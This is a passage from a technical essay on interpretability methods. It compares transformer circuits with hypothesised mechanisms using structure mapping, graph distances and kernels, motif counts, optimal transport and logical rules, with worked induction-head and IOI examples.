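| raises(X, o) | Replace X's direct contribution to o with its average and check whether the logit falls | Whether X does the same on other prompts |
| suppresses(X, o) | Make the same replacement and check whether the logit rises | Whether X does the same on other prompts |
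| enables(feeds-key(X, Y), raises(Y, o)) | Replace X's contribution to Y's keys and check whether Y's direct contribution to o disappears | Whether Y can get the same information elsewhere on other prompts |

According to Blank's *Learning to See Analogies* (1997), traditional analogy programs assume that two relations can match only if they have the same number and types of arguments. Suppose one researcher writes feeds-key(A, B) and another also records the position where it happens, as in feeds-key(A, B, position). A program with this rule could not match the two statements. The researcher therefore has to include positions in both descriptions or in neither. Leaving them out is hard, because the induction circuit works only if the previous-token head writes its record at the position the induction head will later look for.

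### A constructed induction match

The network in this example is imaginary. The described mechanism has a previous-token part (prev), a matching part (match) and an output (out):

- feeds-key(prev, match)
- raises(match, out)
- enables(feeds-key(prev, match), raises(match, out))

The network has three heads, A, B and C, and an output o. Measurements support three statements about it:

- feeds-key(A, B)
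- raises(B, o)
- raises(C, o)

The first statement in the mechanism can match only `feeds-key(A, B)`, which pairs `prev` with `A` and `match` with `B`. The second can match either `raises(B, o)` or `raises(C, o)`. One-to-one correspondence prevents `match` from being paired with both `B` and `C`, leaving two mappings to compare. Each matched relation counts as 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Mapping | Matched relations | Score |
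|---|---|---|
| prev→A, match→B, out→o | feeds-key, raises | 2 |
| match→C, out→o | raises | 1 |

The mapping to B is better because B has both relations that the matching part has in the mechanism. In the mapping to C, prev has no counterpart because no recorded head feeds C's keys.

The winning mapping projects the unmatched enables statement as a candidate inference: enables(feeds-key(A, B), raises(B, o)). If this inference is correct, cutting A's path into B's keys should remove B's effect on o. Suppose B normally adds 2.0 to the logit. If the cut reduces this to about zero, the inference holds. If B still adds 1.9, it finds the right token another way, perhaps by using positions, which Elhage and colleagues noted some models could do. The network is then not running the described mechanism, even though the mapping matched every part and both simple relations.

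The experimenter should measure B's own contribution here instead of the total logit. C also raises o, and it might do so more strongly when B fails, as backup name movers compensated in the IOI circuit. The total could then stay the same even if the inference about B was correct.

How much the experiment adds depends on how the researcher established feeds-key(A, B). If the researcher observed that B attends elsewhere without A, the effect on the output is a new prediction. If the researcher inferred feeds-key(A, B) from a change in the output after cutting the path, as the edge test in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* would allow, the candidate inference largely repeats a measurement already in the description.

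SME would also draw a prediction from the losing mapping. It would create a placeholder for the missing partner of prev and infer that some unknown component feeds C's keys and thereby enables C's effect. This might be true. If nobody had measured what feeds C, the gap between 2 and 1 would only show that the researcher had studied B more than C.

### How the vocabulary decides the result

Suppose that A also feeds C, but through C's values instead of its keys. A then changes what information C moves without changing where C attends. Adding feeds-value(A, C) to the network's description would not affect either score, because the mechanism has no feeds-value relation to match it.

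A second researcher describes the same network with a generic relation, connects, in place of both feeds-key and feeds-value. The mechanism now has connects(prev, match) and raises(match, out). The network has connects(A, B), connects(A, C), raises(B, o) and raises(C, o). With prev mapped to A, mapping match to B still scores 2, but mapping it to C now scores 2 as well. The network hasn't changed, so the first result depended on the choice of vocabulary.

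The first vocabulary is preferable here because the induction mechanism depends on the difference between keys and values. That distinction comes from the architecture, so a researcher would have reason to draw it even if they had never heard of induction. A generic vocabulary can also hide the sign of an effect. In the IOI circuit, the name movers and the negative name movers attend mostly to the same name but push its logit in opposite directions. If the description had only the relation affects(head, logit), either class of head could fill the role of copying the name to the output.

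A vocabulary that is too specific can keep synonyms, such as "boosts" and "raises", from matching. A more serious problem is predicates that assume the hypothesis being tested. For example, a researcher could label a connection "supplies-induction-record" and then find that it matches the relation of the same name in the mechanism. The researcher would have already decided that the network does induction when choosing the label.

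One remedy for mismatched words is to break relations down into simpler ones. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, SME cannot match louder(Fred, Gina) with bigger(Bruno, Peewee). It can match them if both are rewritten with the same relation, as greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina)) and greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee)), because only the functions then differ.

Breaking relations down into simpler ones is also risky for a network. A researcher might rewrite raises(B, o) as greater(logit-with(B, o), logit-without(B, o)), and suppresses(N, o) as greater(logit-without(N, o), logit-with(N, o)). Both are accurate, but SME can now miss the important difference between raising an output and suppressing it. It can match the two inequalities by pairing logit-with in one with logit-without in the other, so that B corresponds to N.

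*Structure Transfer* (2025), a paper on applying known mappings between representations, mentions higher-order versions of structure mapping that can map one predicate to another. Such a method could match feeds-key with feeds-query. This might help with the masked diffusion models in which the neighbour head feeds queries as well as keys, because it would show that their circuit is related to the textbook one. But it would also hide the difference between the two circuits unless it penalised or reported the substitution.

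### Where one-to-one mapping fails

Even with a good vocabulary, the parts of a network may not correspond one-to-one with the parts of a mechanism. Several heads often share a role. Wang and colleagues found three name movers and four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. In the model studied in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, each layer has nine heads, and their average attention pattern matches a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

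Suppose that every head in this first layer fed the keys of every head in the second, and that every second-layer head raised the output. Any first-layer head could then be prev and any second-layer head could be match, giving 81 mappings that each score 2. SME returns at most three of these by default. Each mapping would leave out 16 of the 18 heads. A researcher who took one mapping as the circuit would wrongly expect the behaviour to fail after removing its two heads.

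A role can also disappear from the description when several heads share it. If the researcher asserts the relation *raises* only for heads that add at least 0.5 to the logit, three heads that add 0.4 each will not qualify, although together they add 1.2. SME then has nothing in the description to match to the role.

If one part of the mechanism could correspond to several heads, candidate inferences would become ambiguous. Suppose match corresponds to both B1 and B2. Since match appears twice in the enables statement, there are four ways to fill it in. Two are sensible, such as the inference that cutting A's path into B1's keys removes B1's effect. The other two are that cutting A's path into one head's keys removes the other head's effect, which the mechanism gives no reason to believe.

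The opposite problem arises when one head has several roles. The induction heads in the IOI circuit write both a pointer to the subject's first occurrence and a signal that the name is repeated. If a described mechanism had one part that detects repetition and another that locates the earlier occurrence, one-to-one mapping would let an induction head fill only one of these roles. The other role would go to a different head or stay unfilled, and the score would fall even though the network performs both functions.

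Roles can also belong to directions in activation space instead of whole heads. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) treats the vector for a token as a sum of features, each with its own direction. A head attends from one token to another because particular features are present in the two tokens, and it may ignore all the other features. In the paper's toy model, a table T specifies how much each pair of features should add to the attention score before rescaling. If the first token contains features in amounts fᵢ and the second in amounts gⱼ, the target score is

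score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ Tᵢⱼ gⱼ

One nonzero entry in T might make the head attend to the earlier copy of a name, while another might make it attend from a verb to its subject. A statement such as feeds-key(A, B) does not distinguish these cases, so it could be true just because A supplies a feature used in the first. The paper argues that a head's singular vectors, which are pairs of directions obtained by factoring its weight matrix, line up with the features the head responds to. If so, they would be better objects for a relational description than the whole head.

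Another option is to use features learned by a second model. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a language model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a more interpretable component trained to approximate them, and traces the steps of the computation on a given prompt. The attribution graph this produces already consists of objects and connections, so it would be easy to rewrite as statements. But the statements would describe the replacement model, and a match would apply to the original only to the extent that the two compute in the same way. According to Neuronpedia, researchers can use these graphs to form hypotheses about circuits and then test them by intervention.

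Learned features do not guarantee one part per role either. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, split features and features that vary with the random seed among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features. If a feature splits in two, two objects share what had been one role, and the one-to-one problem recurs at a finer scale. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found that transcoders can discover interesting structure, but it also reported hints that different sparse models break the same mechanism down differently. Two researchers studying the same network could therefore give SME different objects to match.

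### Grouping components

When several heads share a role, the researcher can treat them as one object. If B1 and B2 form a group G, the network's description contains feeds-key(A, G) and raises(G, o), and one-to-one mapping works again. The candidate inference then clearly means that cutting A's path into the keys of both heads removes their combined effect. A joint ablation would detect the three heads that add 0.4 each. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they sorted 26 heads into seven classes.

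A head that has several roles has to be split, so grouping does not help with it. Grouping also gives the researcher many options. There are five ways to sort three heads into groups, 115,975 ways to sort ten, and about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways to sort 26. If a researcher tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest score, that score doesn't show how extensive the search was.

Some groupings create a match that no single component supports. Suppose A feeds the keys of head D, but D has no effect on the output. Another head, C, raises the output but receives nothing from A. Neither head has both relations that the mechanism requires, so the best score is 1. If the researcher groups C and D as G, then feeds-key(A, G) is true because of D and raises(G, o) is true because of C. The score rises to 2, although nothing connects the two facts.

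Measuring group G as a whole doesn't prevent this error. Cutting A's path into G's keys changes where D attends, and removing G lowers the logit because C is removed with it, so both statements pass. The candidate inference exposes the error. If the inference were correct, cutting A's path into G's keys would remove G's effect on the output, but C's contribution stays the same.

A stricter rule would assert a relation for a group only if it holds for every member. The redundant pair B1 and B2 would pass, while C and D would fail. But the rule would also reject groups whose members are individually too weak to reach the threshold, which are the groups where joint measurement was most useful. A sensible compromise might be to allow joint measurement but require the enables relation to hold for the group before counting it as a match.

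Grouping more of the network's components into each object makes a match easier to find but less informative. When the objects are whole attention layers, as in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the induction description requires only a connection from the first layer to the second layer's keys and another from the second layer to the output. A match at this level shows that the network has the described overall structure, but not which heads are involved or whether the same heads carry out both parts of the mechanism. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of the interpretation of a graph, though its validation is only correlational so far. Automation would make the choices repeatable, but someone would still have to choose the rule the program follows.

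### The objection to hand-built descriptions

SME's critics Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) raised a more general version of this worry in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They argued that the difficult part of making an analogy is forming suitable descriptions. People can perceive the same information in different ways depending on the context, so no situation has one fixed description. If a program receives two descriptions that already contain the relevant relations and little else, the person who wrote them has already done most of the analogy-making. They found it hard to avoid concluding that SME's published inputs had been written at least partly with the intended analogies in mind.

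They went further and claimed that adding a separate module to supply the descriptions could not solve the problem. In their view, perception and mapping are inseparable even in principle, because what people notice in a situation depends on what they are comparing it with. Their alternative was a program called Copycat, which solves letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Copycat starts with a sparse description of the strings and adds groups and sequences while it looks for correspondences. Whether it treats aabbcc as six letters or three pairs depends partly on the other strings in the puzzle.

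Forbus and colleagues, who included two of SME's creators, disputed both the facts and the conclusion. They pointed out that SME's inputs typically contain irrelevant information and misleading matches, so the program must choose the winning mapping from a much larger set of possible mappings. The water description, for example, includes the beaker's diameter and the water's flat top. In some projects, other programs computed the descriptions that SME used. Gentner and Forbus add that computed descriptions have become usual over the past two decades, whereas researchers wrote most of the earlier ones by hand.

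Their main example was PHINEAS, a program that learns physical theories by analogy. In one case, it receives a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, but it has no theory of heat. When its existing theories fail to explain the changes, it searches for a past example with similar behaviour and finds one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME aligns the two behaviours and projects the explanation, which gives PHINEAS a new process in which temperature takes the place of pressure. The program then has to identify what serves as the path for the flow. It uses background knowledge, such as the fact that an immersed object touches the liquid, and draws further analogies if needed. Finally, it simulates the new theory to check whether the theory explains the original observations.

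So PHINEAS has the flexibility the critics wanted, because it extends its description in response to a mapping, but SME remains a separate part of the program. Forbus and colleagues compare this to the lungs and the circulation, which depend heavily on each other but which scientists can still study separately. They also counted the relations in a demonstration problem for each program and found 88 for PHINEAS and 15 for Copycat.

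Forbus and colleagues argue that Copycat is hand-tailored too. It can match different concepts, such as successor and predecessor, only if its designers have linked them in advance. The designers also set numbers that control how easily each concept can stand in for another, and Forbus and colleagues argue that the only justification for these numbers is that they make the program behave in an appealing way.

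The reply is convincing on the narrower points. PHINEAS shows that a program can build and revise descriptions without merging perception and mapping, and Copycat's links are also the work of its designers. But the reply does not show that descriptions are a minor influence. Forbus and colleagues say that the results of a comparison depend crucially on the representations, and they accept that some of SME's labels carry little meaning. Even a large description can be biased, since a person or a program can produce 88 relations that all favour one answer.

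### When the encoder already knows the hypothesis

Both sides in 1998 were mainly interested in how people think, so Forbus and colleagues treated an input as a construal, meaning the knowledge a particular person might bring to a topic in a particular context. On this view, the two ways of writing that an object is red could each accurately describe how someone saw it on a different occasion.

This defence isn't available for a network, because whether A feeds B's keys doesn't depend on how a researcher sees it. Researchers can check whether it does. If the person encoding the network invents a convenient relation, someone else can repeat the measurement and find that the relation is false. That answers part of the 1992 objection.

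The researcher's choice of what to measure can still bias the score. A researcher who expects induction will run the network on repeated sequences, measure the paths into keys, and record effects on the logit of the repeated token. The resulting statements may all be true, but nobody has looked for a path from A into C's values or tested what B does on ordinary text. A researcher with a different hypothesis would have measured other things and perhaps found an equally good match for that hypothesis. In that case, the score of 2 partly reflects what the first researcher was looking for.

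A head may look like an induction head on random repeated tokens and like a source of pointers on the IOI task. On the view of Chalmers and colleagues, this is to be expected, because there is no neutral description to start from. The prompts determine which facts the researcher sees, but for a given set of prompts and a given measurement, the network determines the result. It therefore seems too strong to conclude that any match between a network and a mechanism is a product of the perspective of whoever writes the description. The researcher should state the prompts as part of the description and claim a match only for those prompts.

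The 1998 reply suggests a safeguard, which is to have a separate procedure write the network's description. The procedure would take predicates such as feeds-query, feeds-key and feeds-value from the architecture and measure every edge, not only the expected ones. The researcher would fix the prompts, threshold and grouping rule before seeing any scores. Ablating each edge in turn, as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* did, is close to this. The description would contain many irrelevant relations, which is useful because the expected mapping would then have competing mappings. It would still depend on the choice of units and prompts.

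A small match is weak evidence. Suppose the procedure keeps 1% of the 9,504 possible feeds-key statements in GPT-2 small, or about 95, and finds that 10 of the 144 heads raise the output. Even if the two facts were unrelated, we would expect six or seven of those connections to end in a head that raises the output. Each would match the induction description with the full score of 2, so a researcher who already knew the hypothesis and reported one such pair would have very little evidence for it.

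As another check, the researcher can write a decoy before encoding the network. The decoy is a second mechanism in the same vocabulary that is wrong in a known way, such as using `feeds-value` where the hypothesis uses `feeds-key`. If the decoy scores as well as the hypothesis, the score gives no reason to prefer the hypothesis. This check also shows when the vocabulary is too coarse to express the claim. For example, if the generic relation `connects` replaced both relations, the two descriptions would be identical.

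Knowing the hypothesis does the most harm when the researcher revises the description after seeing the mapping. PHINEAS also has to revise, because its first analogy leaves gaps, but it checks the extended theory against the original observations. The equivalent for a network is to take a new measurement for each unmatched relation and record the result even if it lowers the score. In the constructed example, the encoder chose the heads, the relations and the threshold, but cannot control whether cutting A's path into B's keys removes B's contribution.

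## Comparing circuits as graphs and as logical rules

A set of statements such as feeds-key(A, B) is also a graph, with an edge from A to B labelled "key". Several methods compare circuits as graphs without using SME. Their designers mostly wanted to compare two circuits, and some of the methods don't work when one side is a described mechanism.

### Graph edit distance

The *graph edit distance* between two graphs is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, where each change adds or removes a node or an edge. Mechanistic Validity's *B06 — Template Distance*, a documentation page for circuit-comparison software, applies this to circuits and divides by their combined size:

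d = edits / (|V₁| + |V₂| + |E₁| + |E₂|)

|V| is the number of nodes in a circuit and |E| the number of edges.

Suppose two circuits use the same heads A and B and the same output o. In the first, A feeds B and B feeds the output (A→B, B→o). In the second, both heads feed the output directly (A→o, B→o). Removing A→B and adding A→o turns the first into the second, so the distance is 2, or 2/10 = 0.2 after normalisation. Circuits that share nothing have a normalised distance of 1, because turning one into the other requires deleting all of its nodes and edges and adding all of the other's. Mechanistic Validity gives 0.5 for completely different circuits, which would be right for circuits of equal size if a single edit could replace one node or edge with another.

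Now suppose both circuits have the form A→B→o, but B raises the output in one and lowers it in the other, as name movers and negative name movers do in the IOI circuit. The edges are identical, so the distance is zero even though the effects are opposite. If each edge carries a sign and changing a sign counts as one edit, the distance becomes 1. That is half the distance between the first pair of circuits, although reversing the effect on the output seems at least as important as rerouting A. The researcher could count a sign change as more than one edit, but the method doesn't specify how many. Signs also don't capture every difference. Mechanistic Validity warns that two circuits can share a topology and compute different things because their weights differ.

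Comparing circuits from two networks requires deciding which nodes count as the same. Suppose a second network has the circuit C→D→o, where C and D do what A and B do in the first. If heads match only when their layer and number agree, the two circuits may share only the output node. Turning one into the other then takes eight edits, which gives a normalised distance of 0.8 between two copies of one mechanism. Ignoring the labels reduces the distance to zero, but then the program has to find the pairing of nodes that needs the fewest edits, a search as hard as SME's. Without labels, the program could also pair a head with an MLP layer.

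Edit distance can compare a network with a description if the nodes on both sides carry role names, such as prev and match. Somebody must first decide which head is prev, so edit distance can only score a mapping that already exists. SME's score only adds up what matches, whereas edit distance also increases with every extra node and edge in the network. If the IOI circuit were compared with its three-step algorithm, the negative and backup name movers would all count as errors. This is reasonable for a claim that the description covers the whole circuit, but not for a claim that the network merely contains the described mechanism. A large distance also doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because structurally different circuits can implement the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues.

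### Graph kernels

A *graph kernel* summarises each graph as a list of counts and compares the lists, which avoids the search for a pairing. The Weisfeiler–Lehman (WL) kernel starts by giving each node a label, such as "head" or "output". It then gives each node a new label that combines its own label with those of its neighbours, and can repeat this for several rounds. To measure the similarity of two graphs, it multiplies each label's count in one graph by its count in the other and adds up the products. The table shows this calculation for the first pair of circuits above, using one round and only outgoing edges.

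| Label | Count in A→B, B→o | Count in A→o, B→o | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head that feeds a head | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that feeds the output | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Output that feeds nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 8. Comparing each circuit with itself in the same way gives 8 for the first and 10 for the second, so the normalised similarity is 8/√(8 × 10), or about 0.89. The score is below 1 because the wiring differs, but the kernel produces no mapping between the circuits, so a researcher can't tell from it which component plays which role.

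Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, tried this on IOI in GPT-2 small. Each of their 120 nodes is the residual stream at one layer and one position. They patched clean activations into corrupted runs of 100 prompts to get each node's profile of effects on the correct name's logit. They weighted the edge between two nodes by the correlation between their profiles, and kept each node's five strongest outgoing edges.

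Such an edge is not a connection in the computation graph. Two nodes that respond to the same property of the prompts will correlate even if neither feeds the other. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also define a causal edge from u to v, which requires patching both nodes together:

w(u→v) = average of E(u, v) − E(u)

E is the effect of restoring the nodes in brackets. They interpret a large positive weight as a sign that v mediates the effect of u. But if u acts only through v, restoring u already restores v, so also restoring v adds nothing and the weight is zero. A large weight seems instead to show that v carries something u did not supply.

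Patching every pair takes a lot of compute, so they checked only a sample of edges this way. Restoring the source changed the destination's activation more for the most strongly correlated pairs (0.373) than for random pairs (0.122). Their separate measure of mediation at the output was no higher for the correlated pairs (0.018) than for the random ones (0.073). The correlations therefore identify places that influence each other, but there is little evidence that the effect on the answer travels along those edges.

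The main test was whether a classifier could identify which of two kinds of corruption had produced a graph. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One kind replaced a name with a distractor, and the other swapped the two names. The two kinds of corrupted prompt differ in how often each name occurs, so Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri added a second pair of corruptions with matching name counts.

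| What the classifier sees | Original pair | Balanced pair |
|---|---|---|
| Six surface cues from the prompt | 100% | 55% |
| Raw patching effects, without a graph | 100% | 100% |
| Sign of each edge | 100% | 100% |
| WL counts | 91% | 100% |
| Edges with shuffled targets | 51% | 50% |

On the original pair, the perfect scores mean little because the prompts alone give the answer. On the balanced pair, the graphs contain information about how the network responds, but so do the raw effects they were computed from. A harder test used four conditions from three tasks, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Edge signs reached 73% and WL counts 59%, while the raw effects and the surface cues each reached 76%. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore present the graphs as a compressed, inspectable form of the patching data, and insist that any claim about circuits be backed by results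 that beat these simpler baselines.

All of these comparisons are between a network and itself under different conditions. The edge features require graphs with the same nodes, so they can't compare GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, whose graphs have 66 nodes. The WL kernel could compare a circuit with a described mechanism if both were written as graphs with the same labels. But the labels in this study include the layer and position, which a description of induction doesn't specify.

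### Motif counts

A *motif* is a small pattern of connections that occurs more often in a graph than in comparable random graphs. Biologists use motifs to characterise gene networks. The best known is the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B.

An unreviewed analysis counted all 16 possible three-node patterns in 99 Neuronpedia attribution graphs covering tasks such as arithmetic, code, factual recall and responses to harmful requests. It compared each graph with 1,000 random rewirings that kept the number of edges into and out of every node the same. Feedforward loops were more common than in the rewired versions for all 99 graphs, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations. Simple chains were more common for 97% of the graphs.

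In a graph without cycles, any three nodes that are all connected to each other form a feedforward loop, so the reported excess of loops shows only that connected nodes cluster. The random graphs were also supposed to have only forward edges, yet the analysis reports that patterns with two-way connections were 15 to 17 standard deviations rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones. The random graphs must therefore have contained backward edges, so part of the excess of feedforward loops reflects only the fact that transformers compute in one direction.

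Even with a better random baseline, a motif that occurs in the graphs for every task can't show which mechanism a network uses. A motif is evidence for one mechanism over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose a previous-token head feeds an induction head, and both write directly to the output, forming a feedforward loop. If the graphs for arithmetic and refusal also contain feedforward loops, finding one is no reason to think the network does induction.

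The pattern frequencies could still be informative, as 11 of the 16 differed between task categories. But the overall profiles were very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998 for every pair of categories (1 means identical proportions).

Labels and signs would make a motif more specific. In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, several strong loops reinforce "Austin" along both routes. Another passes the general idea of a capital through an intermediate feature but suppresses it along the direct edge. In an unsigned count, these loops are the same. One could search instead for loops in which A feeds B's keys and lowers C directly, but that motif is already a small described mechanism. Counting can compare networks only with each other or with random graphs, because a description with three parts contains just one triple to count.

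### Optimal transport

Optimal transport replaces an all-or-nothing pairing with a soft one. Each item in one system has some amount of mass to send, each item in the other has some amount to receive, and a table C gives the cost of moving one unit from i to j. The method looks for the plan π, with πᵢⱼ the amount moved from i to j, that delivers everything at the lowest total cost:

W = min over π of Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

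The minimum cost is called the Wasserstein distance. If two heads share a role, the role can send half its mass to each, so the match doesn't have to be one-to-one as it does in SME. In the standard version, however, every item must send or receive its full mass, so even a head unrelated to the mechanism would receive mass from some role.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport to compare features learned by sparse autoencoders. The paper represents each feature by the contexts in which the feature is most active, weighted by its activation in each. The mass moved between contexts is this activation, and each move is weighted according to how far apart the model's activations are for the two contexts.

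For example, suppose one feature has 70% of its weight on "Dallas" and 30% on "Houston", while another has 40% on "Dallas" and 60% on "Houston". If the two words are 0.2 apart, the best plan moves 0.3 of the weight from "Dallas" to "Houston", so the distance between the features is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A feature that is active only on "carrot", which is 1 away from each city, is at a distance of 1 from both features.

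To match features in two layers, Cao and colleagues looked up the activations for both sets of contexts in the same layer and paired each feature with the nearest one from the other layer. They then had a language model caption the paired features and classify the captions as similar or not. The table shows the share of 100 sampled pairs classified as similar.

| Model and layers | Cao and colleagues | Best other method |
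|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 11.6% |

The gains on Gemma are large, but the judge worked from captions of the tokens on which each feature fires, and the method itself optimises something close to that. Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their supposed matches and measured the language model's loss. They take the good results as evidence that matched features have the same function, but this test hardly distinguishes good matches from bad ones. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, all four methods gave losses within 0.0004 of each other, although the judge accepted only 17% of one method's matches.

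Cao and colleagues use the same distance to group the features of a circuit into *supernodes*, sets that a researcher treats as one node. They concatenate the activations from all layers and cluster the features by this distance. To test a supernode, they had a language model caption half of its features and then pick out a held-out member from among features of other supernodes. When the method compressed 200 features of Gemma into 20 groups, the language model was right 64% of the time, against 62% for the best alternative. With 50 features and 5 groups, the method beat the alternatives on Gemma and tied on GPT-2. On the Dallas prompt, it found groups similar to those that people had made by hand.

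Grouping features by context is risky when the goal is to recover their roles, because the distance between features depends on when they are active, not on how they affect later components. A feature that promotes a name and one that suppresses it could be active on the same tokens, and the method would then merge them into one supernode. A researcher who wants to treat supernodes as parts of a mechanism would have to check that the features in each one have similar effects.

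Cao and colleagues compare features only with other features. Their method could also compare features with a description if the description specified when each role should be active. Their test on single-digit addition comes close, because a feature for "the first number is 5" should be active on ten known sums out of 100. People who didn't know which method had produced each match ranked this method's matches for such features well above those of its competitors.

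### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Ordinary transport needs a cost for moving from an item in one system to an item in the other. No obvious cost exists between a role in a description and a head in a network. The *Gromov-Wasserstein distance* does without one by comparing distances within each system:

GW = min over π of Σ (D₁(i, k) − D₂(j, l))² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ

The sum runs over i and k in the first system and j and l in the second. If the plan pairs i with j and k with l, this adds a penalty to the sum unless the distance between i and k equals the distance between j and l.

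Suppose items a, b and c sit in a row, one unit apart, and x, y and z sit in another row with the same spacing. Pairing them in order gives a mismatch of zero. Pairing a with x, b with z and c with y gives a mismatch of 4/9, because two of the three distances no longer agree. But pairing the rows in reverse order also gives zero, since distances are the same in both directions. In a circuit, the reversed pairing would wrongly match the previous-token head with the output.

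To avoid this, D₁ and D₂ can record directed edges, with entry (i, k) equal to 1 if i feeds k and 0 otherwise. The reversed pairing then also has a penalty of 4/9. One of these tables could represent a described mechanism, and the method would then resemble structure mapping in that it matches items only by their relations. It would still need a separate table for each kind of relation to distinguish keys from values.

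In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) use the symmetric version to compare layers. They record how far apart the same inputs are at each layer and look for blocks of layers where these distances stay similar. In BERT, an older language model, the distances between restaurant and business reviews began to change at the ninth block. This suggests where one stage of processing ends, but not what either stage computes. The symmetric version also ignores which input is which, so two layers can count as similar because the plan pairs different reviews.

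Gao and colleagues instead use a probe when they have a target function in mind. A probe is a small model trained to predict the function's value from a layer's activations. This tests the network against a description, but it checks only one value at a time and not the relations between values.

### Rules learned from circuits

The methods described so far return a number or a grouping. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas want a comparison that also shows what two circuits have in common, so they describe circuits with logical rules. They describe each circuit at two levels. A *causal functional signature* records what the components do, based on how much each contributes causally and the roles of the tokens involved. In an IOI sentence, those roles would include the subject and the indirect object. An *architectural signature* records how the components are arranged.

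The causal functional signatures distinguished tasks the network solves by copying through attention heads from tasks in which MLP layers bind pieces of information together. These strategies do differ, but the distinction is coarse because it is largely about which type of component the network uses.

A program learns the architectural signatures by inductive logic programming (ILP). *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) defines ILP as machine learning that induces logical rules from training examples. The program receives facts about each example and searches for a rule that fits the positive examples but not the negative ones.

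The facts have to use scale-invariant predicates, meaning ones that apply to networks of any size. "Is in layer 5" is not scale-invariant because layer 5 is near the middle of a 12-layer model but near the beginning of a 48-layer one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests several ways in which components of different models might correspond. They might perform the same function, sit at the same relative depth, such as halfway up, emerge at the same point in training, or come immediately after heads that perform some other function. All of these criteria except the point in training translate easily into structural predicates.

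What the program learns depends heavily on the negative examples. Suppose that in every copying circuit one head feeds another head's keys and the second head raises the output, while in every binding circuit an MLP layer raises the output. The program could learn this rule:

copying if head(Y) and raises(Y, o)

This rule separates the two groups perfectly without mentioning keys or the first head. ILP systems are often biased toward shorter rules, so the program would have no basis for adding them unless it were given a negative example in which a head raises the output without such an input. A signature can therefore distinguish circuits while leaving out much of how they work.

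### Comparing rules by θ-subsumption

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas compare signatures by *θ-subsumption*. A rule C θ-subsumes a rule D with the same conclusion if replacing C's variables consistently turns every condition in C into a condition in D. The replacement is called θ. For example:

- C: copying if feeds-key(X, Y) and raises(Y, o)
- D: copying if feeds-key(P, Q) and raises(Q, o) and earlier(P, Q)

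Replacing X with P and Y with Q turns both conditions of C into conditions of D, so C θ-subsumes D. D does not θ-subsume C, because no condition in C matches earlier(P, Q). C is therefore the more general rule, and any circuit that satisfies D also satisfies C. If D had feeds-value instead of feeds-key, neither rule would subsume the other.

θ-subsumption works just as well for comparing a description with a network, because a researcher can write the described mechanism as C and use the network's measured statements as the conditions of D. In the constructed induction example, C would match heads A and B, and the third head would not affect the result, although it would increase the edit distance. But the test does not score partial matches. If the measurement of feeds-key(A, B) fell just below the threshold, the result would change from yes to no, whereas SME would still return a mapping,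 with a lower score.

It also lacks SME's one-to-one constraint. If a rule has the conditions raises(X, o) and raises(Y, o), head B alone can satisfy both, because X and Y can both stand for B. This helps when a single head fills two roles, as the induction heads do in the IOI circuit. If a mechanism needs two separate heads, the rule has to include a condition that they are different. Ordinary clauses also can't take whole statements as arguments, so the enables relation from the induction example would need to become a flat relation between A, B and o.

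Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas report that the learned signatures separate circuits by structure substantially better than graph kernels and feature vectors do, and support transfer across model sizes and architecture families. The advantage over kernels is plausible, since a rule can link several conditions through a shared variable while a WL kernel only counts local patterns. How much of the advantage comes from using logic depends on what information the baselines were given. Both kernels and rules would do badly across models of different sizes if their labels included absolute layers. The surface-cue control from the kernel study matters here too, because circuits for different tasks come from different prompts, and a signature could separate the tasks by those differences.

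Transferring a rule across model families is also harder because networks can do the same task differently. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family consistently relied on a few attention heads that write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. A rule that mentions the Qwen heads would correctly fail on those other models, so a rule that covers all the families would have to leave those heads out.

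## Testing a mapping by intervening on the network

Claiming that part of a network holds a certain value implies that changing that part would change the output in a particular way, and the direct test is to make the change. Correlation isn't enough, because a probe may recover a value from a layer's activations even if nothing later in the network uses it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

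### Causal abstraction

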